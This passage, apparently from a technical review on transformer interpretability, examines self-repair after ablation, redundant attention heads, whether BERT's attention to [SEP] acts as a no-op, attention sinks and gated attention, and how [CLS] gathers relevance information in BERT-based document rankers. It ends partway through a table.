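Ahmad and colleagues dispute the usual description of this as a backup switching on. They varied the activation of one or two neurons that carried just over half of the true-or-false signal in four decoders, and measured the contribution E of later neurons and other small components:

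E(λ) = own + γλ

If γ is negative, the component opposes the signal even in the intact model. With own = 0 and γ = −2, it contributes −2 at the original dose and 0 at the midpoint. Removing the signal therefore raises the output by 2 through this component, but only because the component no longer offsets the signal. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at held-out doses fairly well.

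This fits the name-mover case better than the word "backup" suggests, because those heads contributed 0.57 before anything was removed. A head can support the answer overall and still have a negative slope. But Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task in detail, and only seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small followed the line.

The normalisation's share of the compensation is uncertain. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* puts it at possibly 30%, while Ahmad and colleagues found at most 4.5% in their task. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance. There is no standard correction factor, because compensation varies greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeds the original loss.

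All these language-model measurements come from decoders, so we can't use them to determine how strongly BERT compensates. Less compensation is possible in the last layer of a BERT classifier than in earlier ones, since only a feed-forward network, the normalisation and the classifier follow a head in layer 12. Researchers can measure compensation by comparing the total effect with the direct effect, or by freezing later heads as Gong and colleagues did.

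### Heads and weights that back each other up

Two heads can make each other look unimportant even if neither responds to the other's removal. Suppose each of two heads adds 4 to the lead of the correct class in a two-class model, and nothing else contributes:

| Removed | Logit lead | Probability of correct class | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 99.97% | – |
| Head A | 4 | 98.2% | 1.8 points |
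| Head B | 4 | 98.2% | 1.8 points |
| Both | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0 points |

Removing both heads lowers the probability 14 times as much as the two single removals combined. But the effects add up in logits, where each single removal reduces the lead by 4 and removing both reduces it by 8. The apparent redundancy here therefore comes entirely from the measure. If a later layer instead needed only one of the heads to produce the full lead, removing either head alone would have no effect in logits either.

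Ye reports a similar contrast for heads with large gradients but small individual effects. In the sorting models, removing one such head reduced accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing all of them at once reduced it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times more than the individual results predict, but that figure compares the joint loss with the average loss for a single head. Each model had three or four such heads, so the individual losses would sum to about 11 points, and the joint loss is about four times that. The results also varied widely between models. In one, accuracy fell by 9 points when the heads were removed singly and by 14 when they were removed together. In another, removing them one at a time slightly improved accuracy, while removing them together reduced it from 73% to zero.

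The same redundancy occurs among the weights of a single head. For the pairs of tokens with similar value vectors described earlier, Edin and colleagues found that ablating the two largest logits together consistently had more effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each separately. As in the earlier example with two [SEP] tokens, this redundancy affects masking but not zeroing.

Testing every pair of BERT-base's 144 heads would take 10,296 joint removals. Gong and colleagues need far fewer runs because they first remove a set of heads already known to matter, then measure how much each other head's effect grows. This method ranked a true backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single removals. The figure fell to 40% when they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at a similar depth, so general damage does not fully explain the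 method's accuracy. The method was much less accurate across twelve other tests, where its average rank correlation with measured compensation was only 0.12.

### Checking a claim that a weight or head matters

- Check what the code changed. For a head, the change must come before the output matrix. For a weight, look at whether the remaining weights still sum to one.
- Find out what replaced the original value, and whether a second replacement gives a similar result.
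- Make sure the measure had room to move. Unchanged accuracy near 0% or 100% is weak evidence of no effect.
- If the claim is that a head matters, look for a larger effect than that of random heads from the same layers, on examples that played no part in selecting it. A claim about one task also needs a comparison with another task.
- If the claim is that a head or weight does not matter, look for joint removals and a test for compensation. The same information may also reach the output through weights that the experiment left in place.

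## Attention to [SEP]: is it a way of doing nothing?

Over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 falls on [SEP], a token with no meaning of its own. Clark and colleagues proposed the best-known explanation, that this attention is a no-op (a programming term for an instruction that does nothing). The softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, so a head must attend to something even when it has nothing useful to add to a token. If the value vector of [SEP] is close to zero, the head can attend to [SEP] and leave that token almost unchanged.

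Under the no-op hypothesis, a head does nothing when it attends to [SEP], but BERT's predictions would probably still change if that attention went elsewhere. Masking [SEP] would make the head add something to tokens it would otherwise leave unchanged. Zeroing the attention to [SEP] should therefore have a small effect, while masking [SEP] should probably have a large one. The best-known evidence from BERT bears only on the prediction about zeroing.

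### The case for a no-op

Clark and colleagues found that more than 90% of the attention from [SEP] went to [SEP] itself and the other [SEP] token. This is evidence against a rival explanation they considered first, in which [SEP] collects information about its whole segment and other heads then read it from there. If that were right, heads should spread the attention of [SEP] over the words of the segment.

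This makes it unlikely that [SEP] summarises the text, but it could still carry other information. Its starting vector includes a position and a segment embedding, so [SEP] can mark where a segment ends without attending to any word. It could also give every token the same vector in every text. That vector would carry no information about the text, but BERT's later layers may still depend on it, as a linear model depends on its constant term.

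Some heads have a recognisable function, such as head 10 of layer 8, in which direct objects attend to their verbs. With [SEP] and [CLS] excluded, the word that received the most attention was the right verb for 86.8% of direct objects in newspaper text, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word two places to the left. In this head, words that aren't nouns mostly attended to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues add that including the special tokens made no significant difference to the accuracy of most heads, so these heads seem to attend to [SEP] mainly when the relation they detect is absent.

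A conditional no-op would produce this attention pattern, but so would a head that got a vector from [SEP] meaning "no verb found" that later layers used. Clark and colleagues also based this point on example maps rather than a count over all heads.

Clark and colleagues then computed the absolute gradient of the masked-word loss with respect to each attention weight. Attention to [SEP] becomes high in layer 5, and its gradients are very small from that layer on. They conclude that attending more or less to [SEP] does not substantially change BERT's outputs, which they take as support for the no-op hypothesis.

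### What the small gradients leave open

Clark and colleagues used the weight gradient, g_i · v_j, which leaves out what happens when attention moves from [SEP] to other tokens. Suppose the value vector of [SEP] is exactly zero. As with the zero-value sink discussed earlier, the head's output is then (1 − a)u, where a is the weight on [SEP] and u is the output without it. If everything after the head is linear, the four measures from the earlier sections become:

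| Measure for [SEP] | Result |
|---|---|
| Weight gradient | 0 |
| Change in loss from zeroing | 0 |
| Logit gradient | −a(1 − a) g · u |
| Change in loss from masking | a g · u |

The weight gradient and the effect of zeroing are both zero whatever the rest of the text contains, but the effect of masking depends on g · u, which is how much the loss would respond to the information the head leaves out. If [SEP] were masked for a word that isn't a noun, head 10 of layer 8 would have to add a mixture of other words' value vectors instead, and the weight gradient for [SEP] doesn't show whether that mixture would do harm. In the worked example in the section on removal, masking [SEP] had 27 times the effect of zeroing it.

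Small gradients don't prove that [SEP] contributes little, because its attention weights are so large. If the two [SEP] tokens in a 128-token segment receive half of the attention, each has an average weight of 0.25, while the other 126 tokens average about 0.004. The product of weight and gradient estimates the effect of zeroing a weight. For this product to be smaller for [SEP] than for a typical word, the [SEP] gradient would have to be over 60 times smaller. Clark and colleagues plotted the gradients without multiplying them by the weights. We also need the lengths of [SEP]'s value vectors to know how much it contributes.

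### Large weights on short vectors

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measures how much token j contributes to token i in one head by the length of the vector a_ij f(x_j). Here a_ij is the attention weight and f(x_j) is the value vector after multiplication by the head's part of the output matrix. Because f(x_j) includes the constant that BERT adds to every value vector, it can be short for [SEP] only if the rest of [SEP]'s value vector nearly cancels that constant.

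Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 of the Wikipedia segments that Clark and colleagues had used. Measured by attention weight, [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation were as prominent as before. Measured by the length of their contributions, all of them were generally minor. The lengths of the vectors f(x_j) varied a good deal within a head. In the most variable head, the longest was 13 times the length of the shortest. For the special tokens and punctuation, larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors:

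| Token type | Rank correlation between weight and vector length |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Periods and commas | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

The rank correlation for [SEP] pools about 35 million pairs of attention weights and vector lengths from all 144 heads, so it mixes differences within heads with differences between them, as some heads attend to [SEP] much more than others. It shows that the vectors tend to be shorter where the weights are larger, but not that they are close to zero. The direct evidence that [SEP] adds little is that the weighted vectors are short.

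Kobayashi and colleagues interpret their results as support for the no-op hypothesis, but they also found that rare words had longer vectors than common ones. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, compared with only 0.06 between frequency rank and attention weight. [SEP] ranks 28th in frequency among about 30,000 word types, and the period and comma rank second and third. BERT may therefore give [SEP] short vectors partly because it does so for all very common tokens. Heads could still use [SEP] as a no-op, but short vectors alone would not be a sign of it.

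The short vectors and the small gradients are not independent pieces of evidence either. Let G_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention layer's output for token i. The weight gradient can then be no larger than a product of two lengths:

|g_i · v_j| = |G_i · f(x_j)| ≤ ‖G_i‖ ‖f(x_j)‖

A short f(x_j) therefore makes the weight gradient small. If BERT's vectors for [SEP] are short, the gradients must also be small, so finding both is little more than measuring the same property twice. Brunner and colleagues' effective attention, which showed no peak on [SEP] in the middle layers, depends on the same value vectors.

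The two measurements overlap only partly. The gradient depends on everything after the head, so it can be small even for a long vector if later layers don't use it. The length of the weighted vector includes the attention weight, which the gradient does not. Together they are good evidence that zeroing attention to [SEP] would change little in BERT's middle layers. But neither measurement involves moving the attention to other tokens, so neither can show whether attending to [SEP] is a no-op or doesn't matter at all.

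### No-op sinks and broadcast sinks

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that can make this distinction. It describes two functions that an attention sink can have. A no-op sink has a value vector close to zero, so a head can suppress its own output by attending to it. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, so all the tokens that attend to it receive the same vector. On an attention map, both appear as one token that nearly all the others attend to.

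They also prove how short the vector of a no-op sink has to be. Suppose a token gives the sink a weight of at least 1 − ε, the head's output for that token has a length of at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V. Then:

‖v_sink‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If the sink's attention weight is 0.99 and the head's output is zero, the sink's value vector can be at most about 1% as long as the longest value vector. At a weight of 0.5 it can be as long as the longest one, because the other tokens have enough weight to cancel it. Weights of about a half are common for [SEP], and at that weight a short value vector halves the other tokens' contribution to the head's output but doesn't eliminate it.

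Fesser and colleagues first trained a toy model, a single attention head, on sequences of 32 random vectors. The head had to leave some tokens unchanged and cancel others, so that their output was zero. One further token was the same in every sequence and had no target of its own. After training, the tokens that had to stay unchanged gave this fixed token 99.3% of their attention, while the others gave it 1.2%. After multiplication by the output matrix, the fixed token's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens.

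A second toy model, with two layers, had to add a transformed copy of one token's vector to every token in the sequence. Which token it had to copy depended on the input, and that token became a broadcast sink. Fesser and colleagues then changed the sink's value vector or masked the sink, and measured the mean squared error of the output:

| Change to the sink | Error, no-op sink | Error, broadcast sink in layer 2 |
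|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Value set to zero | 0.019 | 3.073 |
| Value of the sink in another input | 0.019 | 1.949 |
| Value of an ordinary token in another input | 0.500 | 2.013 |
| Sink masked | 0.144 | 2.269 |

Setting the no-op sink's value vector to zero had no visible effect on the error. Masking the sink increased the error almost eightfold, and giving it an ordinary value vector increased it 27-fold. This last change left the attention weights the same, so those weights could transmit a large update. They normally transmitted almost nothing because the sink's value vector was so short. For the tokens that had to stay unchanged, masking altered the output 64 times as much as setting the value vector to zero.

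Replacing the sink's value with the one from another input couldn't have changed anything in the no-op model, because the sink token was always the same. The test was more informative in the broadcast model. There, Fesser and colleagues also compared the output with a target that kept each token's own vector but added the vector copied from the other input. The error against this target fell from 1.91 to 0.23, so the sink's value vector evidently carried the information to be copied.

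Fesser and colleagues designed one toy task to require silence and the other to require broadcasting, so the results show that the interventions can distinguish the two kinds of sink, but not how common each kind is. The researchers also examined pretrained vision transformers. In the largest version of DINOv2, the sinks formed two groups. Sinks in early to middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and gave nearly the same update to every token.

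For the sinks with short vectors, the interventions had the same pattern of effects as in the no-op model. Zeroing the sink's value, or replacing it with the sink's value from another image, changed the final vectors of the image patches only a little. Replacing it with an ordinary value or masking the sink changed them substantially more. For the sinks with ordinary vectors, both zeroing and masking had large effects. But using the sink's value from another image changed the patch vectors much less than using an ordinary value did, so most of what these sinks contributed was the same for every image. The experiment measured changes in the patch vectors, not task accuracy, so we don't know how much these changes would have affected performance on a task.

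The existence of sinks that send out a fixed vector is important for BERT. Clark and colleagues' finding that [SEP] attends almost only to [SEP] counts against its gathering content, but a sink with a fixed vector doesn't need to gather any. Fesser and colleagues did not test BERT. Applied to [SEP], their interventions should have different effects depending on what the attention does:

| Change to [SEP] | No-op | Fixed vector | Information about the text | Attention that doesn't matter |
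|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value set to zero | Small | Large | Large | Small |
| Value from another text of the same length | Small | Small | Large | Small |
| Masked | Large | Large | Large | Small |

For the first row, the gradients and vector lengths from BERT favour either a no-op or attention that doesn't matter. Only masking can distinguish these two. In a partly relevant masking experiment on Laya, the ModernBERT classifier discussed earlier, blocking the option markers' attention to the text and the closing separator left accuracy unchanged. But the experiment changed only the markers' attention, and it blocked attention to the text as well as the separator.

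A masking test on BERT should mask both [SEP] tokens, since either can take over the other's attention. Even then, the freed attention might go mostly to periods, commas or [CLS], which also tend to have short vectors where they receive large weights. The heads would then still output almost nothing, and the small effect of masking would look like evidence against a no-op. A large effect would also be ambiguous. Fesser and colleagues caution that removing a token that receives most of the attention can disrupt other computations, so they treat masking as a test of whether the model needs the sink, not of what the sink does.

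### Giving heads another way to output nothing

If heads attend to [SEP] only because the softmax makes them attend to something, they should stop once they can output nothing directly. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) proposed changes to attention that allow this, in order to make quantisation (storing a model's numbers at low precision) easier. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, explains that softmax weights never reach exactly zero, so a head that learns to add almost nothing pushes its logits to extreme values. This produces a few unusually large activations, which low-precision formats handle badly.

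One of the changes is the clipped softmax. It stretches the ordinary weights slightly and then cuts them off at 0 and 1:

a_clipped = clip((ζ − γ) a + γ, 0, 1), with ζ ≥ 1 and γ ≤ 0

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.01, for example, any weight below about 0.0099 becomes exactly zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each a weight of 0.0078, so all its weights become zero. The head then outputs nothing, without having to attend to [SEP] or produce extreme logits.

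Gated attention instead leaves the weights alone and multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the layer computes from the vector of the token it is updating:

õ_i = o_i ⊙ σ(W x_i)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, W is a learned matrix and ⊙ again means entry-by-entry multiplication. When the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, whatever it attends to.

If the no-op hypothesis is right about BERT, training with either change should reduce attention to [SEP] without reducing accuracy. Reports from large decoder models fit the general idea. According to Su and colleagues, gated attention reduces sinks and improves performance, and a modified softmax called Softpick eliminates sinks without making the model less capable.

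Fesser and colleagues got a more complicated result when they trained large vision transformers with and without a gate. They counted a head as having a sink if at least 90% of the tokens put at least half of their attention on the same token. They classed a sink as no-op-like if its value vector was at most a fifth of the usual length, and as broadcast-like if it was at least half the usual length.

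| | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| No-op-like sinks per image | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Broadcast-like sinks per image | 0.09 | 3.80 |
| All sinks per image | 0.45 | 3.88 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 60.2% | 61.0% |

The no-op-like sinks disappeared, as the hypothesis predicts. But the model without a gate had only one for every four images across 368 heads, and at most 0.02 per image under a stricter rule that required every token to give the sink at least half of its attention. With the gate, the total number of sinks rose almost ninefold. Heads that could have used the gate to output nothing concentrated their attention on single tokens more often than heads without a gate did, and those tokens had value vectors of ordinary length. Being unable to output nothing therefore can't be the only reason sinks form, at least in this kind of model.

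These counts come from one training run per model, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The accuracy estimates are more reliable because they come from a separate set of longer runs, with three per design. Accuracy averaged 69.4% without the gate and 69.5% with it.

Redesigning a model also answers a different question from intervening on an existing one. If a gated BERT ignored [SEP] and was just as accurate, that would show that such models can learn to work without attending to [SEP]. The original BERT was trained with that attention and might still fail if the attention were masked. Vashishth and colleagues found this pattern in recurrent film-review classifiers, which lost much less accuracy when trained with equal attention weights than when the weights were made equal only at test time.

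### Information in the pattern of attention to [SEP]

Perez and Reinauer (2022), in *The Topological BERT*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the no-op hypothesis. They fine-tuned BERT-base on several classification tasks, then trained a second classifier that received only BERT's attention weights. For each head, they treated the tokens as points in a network. In the main version, the distance between two tokens was 1 minus the larger of the two attention weights between them. They recorded the distance at which each token joined the rest of the network and the loops that formed, then turned these records into small images for the classifier.

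On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, this classifier was 81.2% accurate, about the same as BERT. Always answering "grammatical" would give about 70%. Perez and Reinauer used gradients to rank the heads by how strongly the classifier's output responded to each head's images, then retrained the classifier on the best heads. Its accuracy was 81.0% with ten heads, 82.1% with two and 79.4% with one. Almost all the attention maps they examined, from the three best heads on 20 sentences, showed high attention to [SEP]. They conclude that attention to [SEP] contains useful information and isn't only a way for a head to do nothing.

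In a head like this, a token usually joins the network through [SEP], at a distance of 1 minus its weight on [SEP]. The classifier's input from such a head therefore mainly reflects how strongly each token attends to [SEP]. Tokens that joined at distances of about 0.7 to 0.8, meaning their strongest link had a weight of only 0.2 to 0.3, pushed the classifier towards "ungrammatical".

But a no-op head's attention pattern should still be informative. If a head attends to [SEP] only when its function doesn't apply, its weights on [SEP] show where the function applies. In the head that links objects to verbs, a word that puts little weight on [SEP] may be a direct object. An outside classifier can detect this from the weights even if [SEP] adds nothing to any token.

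BERT's later layers receive sums of value vectors, not the attention weights themselves. If the value vector of [SEP] is close to zero, the weight on [SEP] only affects how much the head takes from the other tokens. Later layers could respond to how much the head added, so BERT may well use the information in the attention pattern, but the classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether it does.

Fine-tuning is another possible explanation for that accuracy. The attention weights came from a model fine-tuned on the same task, and the best heads were mostly in deep layers, where the tokens' vectors may already reflect BERT's prediction. As fine-tuning went from 4 to 20 epochs, the classifier's accuracy rose from 81.2% to 83.3% and BERT's rose from 80.8% to 83.3%. But the classifier did not simply reproduce BERT's predictions. On a film-review task, Perez and Reinauer collected 89 altered reviews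 that had changed BERT's prediction, and the classifier's prediction stayed the same for 46 of them.

The heads with strong attention to [SEP] were not essential to the classifier either. When Perez and Reinauer left out the highest-ranked heads and trained the classifier on the rest, it did about as well as with the full set. Leaving out a head only removed its images from the classifier's input. BERT still ran with all 144 heads, so the experiment did not measure how removing attention to [SEP] would affect BERT's own predictions.

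## How [CLS] gathers information: gradients and ablations in document rankers

Search engines often rank documents in two steps. A fast method such as BM25, which scores documents by the words they share with the query, selects perhaps 100 candidates. A slower model then reorders them. This model is often a cross-encoder, which reads the query and one document together and outputs a relevance score.

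Cross-encoders built on BERT are a good test of what attention does. Their input is [CLS], the query, a [SEP] token, the document and a second [SEP]. A small classifier computes the score from the final [CLS] vector alone. [CLS] starts with the same vector for every input, so anything that distinguishes a relevant document from an irrelevant one has to reach it through attention.

Each of the five parts can attend to itself and to the other four, which gives 25 directions of attention. For example, in [CLS] ← document, [CLS] attends to the document, so information moves from the document to [CLS]. Blocking a direction removes many weights at once, which makes it less likely that a few remaining weights hide the effect of the ones removed. With a 10-token query and a 100-token document, blocking query ← document removes 1,000 weights in every head.

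### Earlier studies of BERT rankers

*An Analysis of BERT in Document Ranking* (Zhan, Mao and colleagues, 2020) found that BERT puts surplus attention on tokens that occur in most documents, such as periods. It also found that the query tokens collect information from the document, while the document tokens' vectors depend little on the query. The distribution of attention was about the same for relevant and irrelevant documents, so attention maps alone could not explain the ranking. Zhan and colleagues therefore added gradient attributions, probes and experiments that blocked attention between query and document.

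This work led to the hypothesis that the model first processes the query and the document separately, then exchanges information between them, and finally passes the result on for the prediction. [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation receive much of the attention in most layers but carry little information about relevance. Later work describes the model in this study as BERT-large, but the code in jingtaozhan's repository for the paper loads a 12-layer BERT-base.

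Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *How Does BERT Rerank Passages?*, asked in which layers the [CLS] vector matters for the score. They inserted an information bottleneck into a 24-layer BERT-large ranker, which mixes every entry x of the token vectors after one layer with random noise ε:

t = μx + (1 − μ)ε

The noise has the same mean and variance as the original vectors. For each input, the method learns the values of μ that minimise this loss:

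L = L_CE + β I

L_CE is the classification loss, I is an upper limit on how much information about the original vectors remains, and β sets the balance between them. Entries that the prediction doesn't need turn into noise, and a token's score is the amount of information that remains. To check these scores, Jiang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring words from the input. The probability of the correct label fell by 0.565, compared with 0.265 for words chosen by integrated gradients and 0.135 for random words.

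The score of [CLS] fell over the first seven layers, fluctuated until layer 16 and then rose to a peak in layer 24. The score of [SEP] tended to rise until layer 16 and then dropped. The peak in layer 24 is partly due to the model's design, since only the [CLS] vector can affect the output after the last layer. The rise from layer 16 is more informative, and it differs from attention in pretrained BERT, where Clark and colleagues found that the heads attending most to [CLS] are in the early layers.

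### Gradients, a learned bottleneck and zeroing in the same models

In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on three models. They measured ranking quality by nDCG@10, which gives credit for relevant documents in the first ten results, and more the higher they rank. A value of 1 means the best possible order.

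| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Parameters | Average nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 12 | 12 | 33 million | 0.53 |
| MonoBERT-base | 12 | 12 | 110 million | 0.52 |
| MonoBERT-large | 24 | 16 | 340 million | 0.52 |

For comparison, BM25 averaged 0.41 and a random order 0.18. The averages cover ten datasets. Four come from the collection of web passages the models were trained on, and the other six contain material from outside that collection: financial questions, biomedical texts, news and encyclopedia questions.

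MonoBERT-base has the same depth as MiniLM but, like MonoBERT-large, was pretrained on BERT's usual masked-word and next-sentence tasks. MiniLM was instead trained to imitate the attention patterns of a larger model. Including MonoBERT-base should help separate the effects of depth and pretraining, but it can't do so fully because the three models were also fine-tuned with different loss functions.

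The first method, neuron integrated gradients, resembles the integrated gradients of Hao and colleagues but follows a different path. Hao and colleagues scaled the attention weights themselves up from zero. Vast and colleagues start from an input x′ in which padding tokens replace the part under study, such as the query, and move its embeddings gradually to those of the real input x:

x(t) = x′ + t(x − x′), for t from 0 to 1

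The score of an attention weight a is then:

NIG(a) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂a) (∂a/∂t) dt

An attention weight gets a high score if it changes along the path and the output F responds to that change. The model recomputes its attention weights at every point, so they always sum to one. However, the embeddings along the path are mixtures of padding and words, which did not occur in training.

For F, Vast and colleagues used σ(z₊ − z₋), where z₊ and z₋ are the model's scores for a relevant and an irrelevant document with the same query, and σ is the sigmoid function. They were therefore looking for weights that help the model tell the two documents apart. They added up the weights' scores within each direction and examined the top 1%, selected either by average score over several datasets or by ranking in the top 1% on every dataset. They did not investigate strongly negative scores.

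The second method is also an information bottleneck, but it restricts the attention weights instead of the token vectors. It multiplies the weights of each direction, in each head, by a learned number between 0 and 1. Training keeps the model's scores close to the originals while pushing as many of these multipliers as possible towards zero. By the end, each direction is either on or off. About 9% of the directions stayed on in MiniLM, 15% in MonoBERT-base and 21% in MonoBERT-large.

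The bottleneck caused no statistically significant loss in nDCG@10, and the largest loss was 0.03. But 22 of the 30 comparisons (three models on ten datasets) showed a loss and only one showed a gain, so the removed directions probably made a small contribution. Individual removed directions could also have been useful in the intact model, because when several directions do the same job, the method needs to keep only one.

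The third method removes a direction by setting its attention weights to zero after the softmax. Vast and colleagues, following Zhan and colleagues, call this "Attention Mask", although masking is normally applied before the softmax. They zero a direction in every head from the first layer up to layer l, repeat this for each l, and report the share of the original nDCG@10 that remains. A random ranking would keep about a third of the original score, so a model can lose all information about relevance without falling to 0%.

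### When [CLS] needs information from the text

In one of these experiments, Vast and colleagues stopped [CLS] from receiving anything through attention, even from itself. Blocking attention to [CLS] this way in every layer made the ranking random, because the [CLS] vector was then the same for every document. When they blocked only the earlier layers and then extended the block to later ones, ranking quality held up until the block reached the last few layers. This pattern was clearest in MiniLM and MonoBERT-base.

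The other two methods also place the transfer to [CLS] late. In MiniLM, the bottleneck retained the transfer in three layers, and it was important by the gradient measure in only one or two. The transfer took more layers in both MonoBERT models. In the last layer of MonoBERT-large, the attention of [CLS] to itself was also important by the gradient measure on some datasets. Vast and colleagues suggest that this model keeps refining the information after it reaches [CLS]. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024), an earlier study by the same group, found that the number of important neurons in MonoBERT peaked around the last two layers, and suggested the same explanation.

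Much of the information collects in the query tokens before it moves to [CLS]. The bottleneck shows this most clearly in layers 8 and 9 of MiniLM and layers 9 and 10 of MonoBERT-base, counting from 0. [CLS] then receives information mostly from the query in MiniLM, and from both the query and the document in the MonoBERT models. This agrees with Zhan and colleagues about the role of the query tokens. But Vast and colleagues found that the query and document exchange information in both directions from the early layers on, not only after each has processed its own words.

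While the blocking experiment kept [CLS] from receiving information, the other tokens could still attend to it, but its vector was the same for every text. The ranking hardly suffered, so the early layers don't need [CLS] to pass on information about the query or the document. Vast and colleagues take this as a sign that [CLS] serves as a no-op in early layers, as [SEP] may do in later ones. The result is equally consistent with [CLS] sending every token a fixed vector that the model does need.

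[CLS] may contain information about relevance before the late drop. Vast and colleagues tested this by giving the [CLS] vector from each layer directly to the final classifier. In MonoBERT-base, the resulting probabilities for relevant and irrelevant documents separated from around layer 3 and soon came close to the model's final prediction. They were much the same up to layer 7 in MiniLM and layer 18 in MonoBERT-large.

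The classifier was trained only on last-layer vectors, so this test can miss information that earlier layers store in another form. The early separation in MonoBERT-base is still hard to explain unless its [CLS] vector already contains some information about relevance in those layers, but blocking [CLS] there did little harm.

These results are compatible because the zeroing test starts from the first layer. When it blocks layers 0 to 6, [CLS] can still read the query and document tokens in layers 7 to 11. If those tokens hold the same information, [CLS] can make up for what it missed. The test therefore shows that the later layers are sufficient, but the earlier ones may still transfer information. Blocking [CLS] from layer l to the last layer would test whether the information it gathers in MonoBERT-base's earlier layers is enough for a good ranking.

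### Gradients and ablations disagree about [SEP]

Averaged over the unfamiliar datasets, the gradients ranked the direction first [SEP] ← query among the most important in both MonoBERT models, but it fell outside the top 1% on at least one of those datasets. The average ranking would mean that moving information from the query into the first [SEP] helps these models recognise relevant documents.

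Several other results suggest that [SEP] carries little or no relevance information. Vast and colleagues applied the same gradient method to the neurons of the feed-forward networks and found that they were unimportant at [SEP] compared with [CLS], the query and the document. If [SEP] received useful information, they would expect the feed-forward networks to process it. This evidence is only suggestive, because attention could also pass information on from [SEP] without any important processing in between.

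Vast and colleagues zeroed all attention among the query and document tokens, both within each part and between the two. Both parts could still attend to [SEP], and it to them, so information could still pass between them indirectly. With the block in all layers, both MonoBERT models fell to the random level on the familiar datasets, so the [SEP] tokens evidently couldn't replace the direct exchange between query and document. On the unfamiliar datasets, the models kept some of their performance, which Vast and colleagues attribute to matching inside [CLS].

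They suggest that the gradient scores are high because [SEP] is an attention sink, which matters because it draws attention away from other tokens rather than because of the information it contains. They also suspect that the MonoBERT models have more parameters than they need and have learned several ways to do the same thing. This could explain why the important directions changed between datasets, and why it was hard to find a sparse bottleneck for MonoBERT-large that preserved its performance.

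The sink explanation is incomplete because it concerns the attention that [SEP] receives, while the high score is for attention from [SEP] to the query. What [SEP] receives from the query could change its key, and therefore how much attention other tokens give it in later layers, but none of the three methods tested this link. The scores may also depend on the path from padding to real text. The attention from [SEP] to the query probably changes a good deal along that path, and a weight can accumulate a high score there even if removing it from the real input would make little difference.

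The models differed most when Vast and colleagues stopped [CLS] from attending to the query and the document in all layers, so that it could attend only to itself and the two [SEP] tokens. MonoBERT-large performed worse than random. MonoBERT-base lost much of its performance but stayed above random, as did MiniLM. They conclude that MiniLM and MonoBERT-base may store some relevance information in [SEP], but that information from the query and document normally overrides it. They also conclude that [SEP] carries no relevance information in MonoBERT-large, but a ranking that is reliably worse than random does contain some, with the sign reversed.

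### Information that leaks through the remaining weight

In another experiment with MiniLM, Vast and colleagues also cut [CLS] off from both [SEP] tokens, so it could receive only its own value vector in every head of every layer. MiniLM still kept around 80% of its original nDCG@10 across all the datasets, which is about as good as the BM25 ranking.

[CLS] appears to know a good deal about documents it can't read. The explanation is in the softmax. Let s_C be the logit with which [CLS] attends to itself and s_j its logit for another token j. The weight of [CLS] on itself is:

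a_C = exp(s_C) / (exp(s_C) + Σ_j exp(s_j))

Zeroing the other weights doesn't change a_C, which still depends on the query, the document and both [SEP] tokens because the softmax denominator includes their terms. If exp(s_C) is 4, a_C is 0.80 when the other terms add up to 1 and 0.25 when they add up to 12. [CLS] receives the same value vector in both cases, but its weight is more than three times as large in the first.

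Each of MiniLM's 144 heads has such a weight, so [CLS] receives up to 144 numbers that depend on the query and the document. The query and document tokens still exchange information, so in later layers these numbers can reflect a detailed comparison of the two. Vast and colleagues acknowledge this leak and consider it more limited in their other experiments.

The experiment that blocked [CLS] completely confirms that the leak runs through this weight. It differs only in that [CLS] also loses its attention to itself, and the ranking then falls to the random level. This result also rules out the possibility that the 80% arose because the edited model gave every document the same score and the ranking program kept them in BM25 order. When [CLS] received nothing, every document got the same score, and the ranking was random.

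The leak also weakens the evidence that [SEP] stores relevance information. When [CLS] loses its attention to the query and the document, its attention weights on the [SEP] tokens and itself still depend on both. MiniLM kept 80% of its performance in this situation without [SEP], so it did not need [SEP] to rank well. For MonoBERT-base, a leak through the remaining weights could explain at least part of the performance it kept.

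Masking the other tokens before the softmax would close this leak. If [CLS] could attend only to itself, a_C would be 1 for every document and the score would always be the same. If it could also attend to the [SEP] tokens, any remaining ability to rank would have to come from information in their vectors. But masking forces [CLS] to take in far more of these few vectors than usual. A third option, zeroing the other weights and fixing the remaining ones at their averages over many inputs, removes the leak without such extreme values.

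Like zeroing, the learned bottleneck multiplies the weights after the softmax, so it has the same weakness. Some of the 91% of directions that appeared unnecessary in MiniLM may still have influenced its scores through the remaining weights.

### Setting the weight of [CLS] by hand

If MiniLM can rank documents by how much [CLS] attends to itself, changing that weight should change the predicted relevance. Vast and colleagues tested this on one query and an unrelated document, which all the intact models scored close to 0 for relevance. They set all other attention weights to 0 and raised the weight of [CLS] on itself from 0 to 1.

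| Model | Correlation between the weight and predicted relevance |
|---|---|
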